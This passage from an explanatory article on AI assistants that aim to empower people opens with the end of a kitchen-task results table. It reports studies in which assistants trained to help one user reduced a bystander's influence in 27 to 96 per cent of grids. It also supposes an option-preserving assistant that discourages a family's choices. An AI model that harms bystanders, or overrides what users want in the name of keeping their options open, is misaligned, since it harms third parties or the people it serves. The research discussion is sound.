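| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The empowering robot did best in all three kitchens. But the robot that inferred rewards was a weak comparison, because it was hardly better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The house-building assistant in Minecraft shows that inferring a goal can work much better than this. None of these tests paired the empowering robot with real people.

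Preserving a person's options can also work against what they want, because many goals require giving up options. The paper's example is a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holiday choices. An assistant that valued only their options would discourage them. In the kitchen, it might discourage someone from cracking the last two eggs. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea where this conflict is milder. Its coding assistant fills in only text that is highly predictable from what the programmer has written, and leaves the design decisions to the programmer.

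Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put an assistant, its user and a bystander in simulated grids where boxes could block the way. In 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions, assistants trained to help the user left the bystander with less influence than a reference assistant did. Even when the layout stayed the same, the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Unlike an assistant that only measures the user's empowerment, a robot that inferred her reward weights could learn that she minds blocking her flatmate's way. But if she doesn't mind, the cooperative game gives the robot no reason to keep the way clear.
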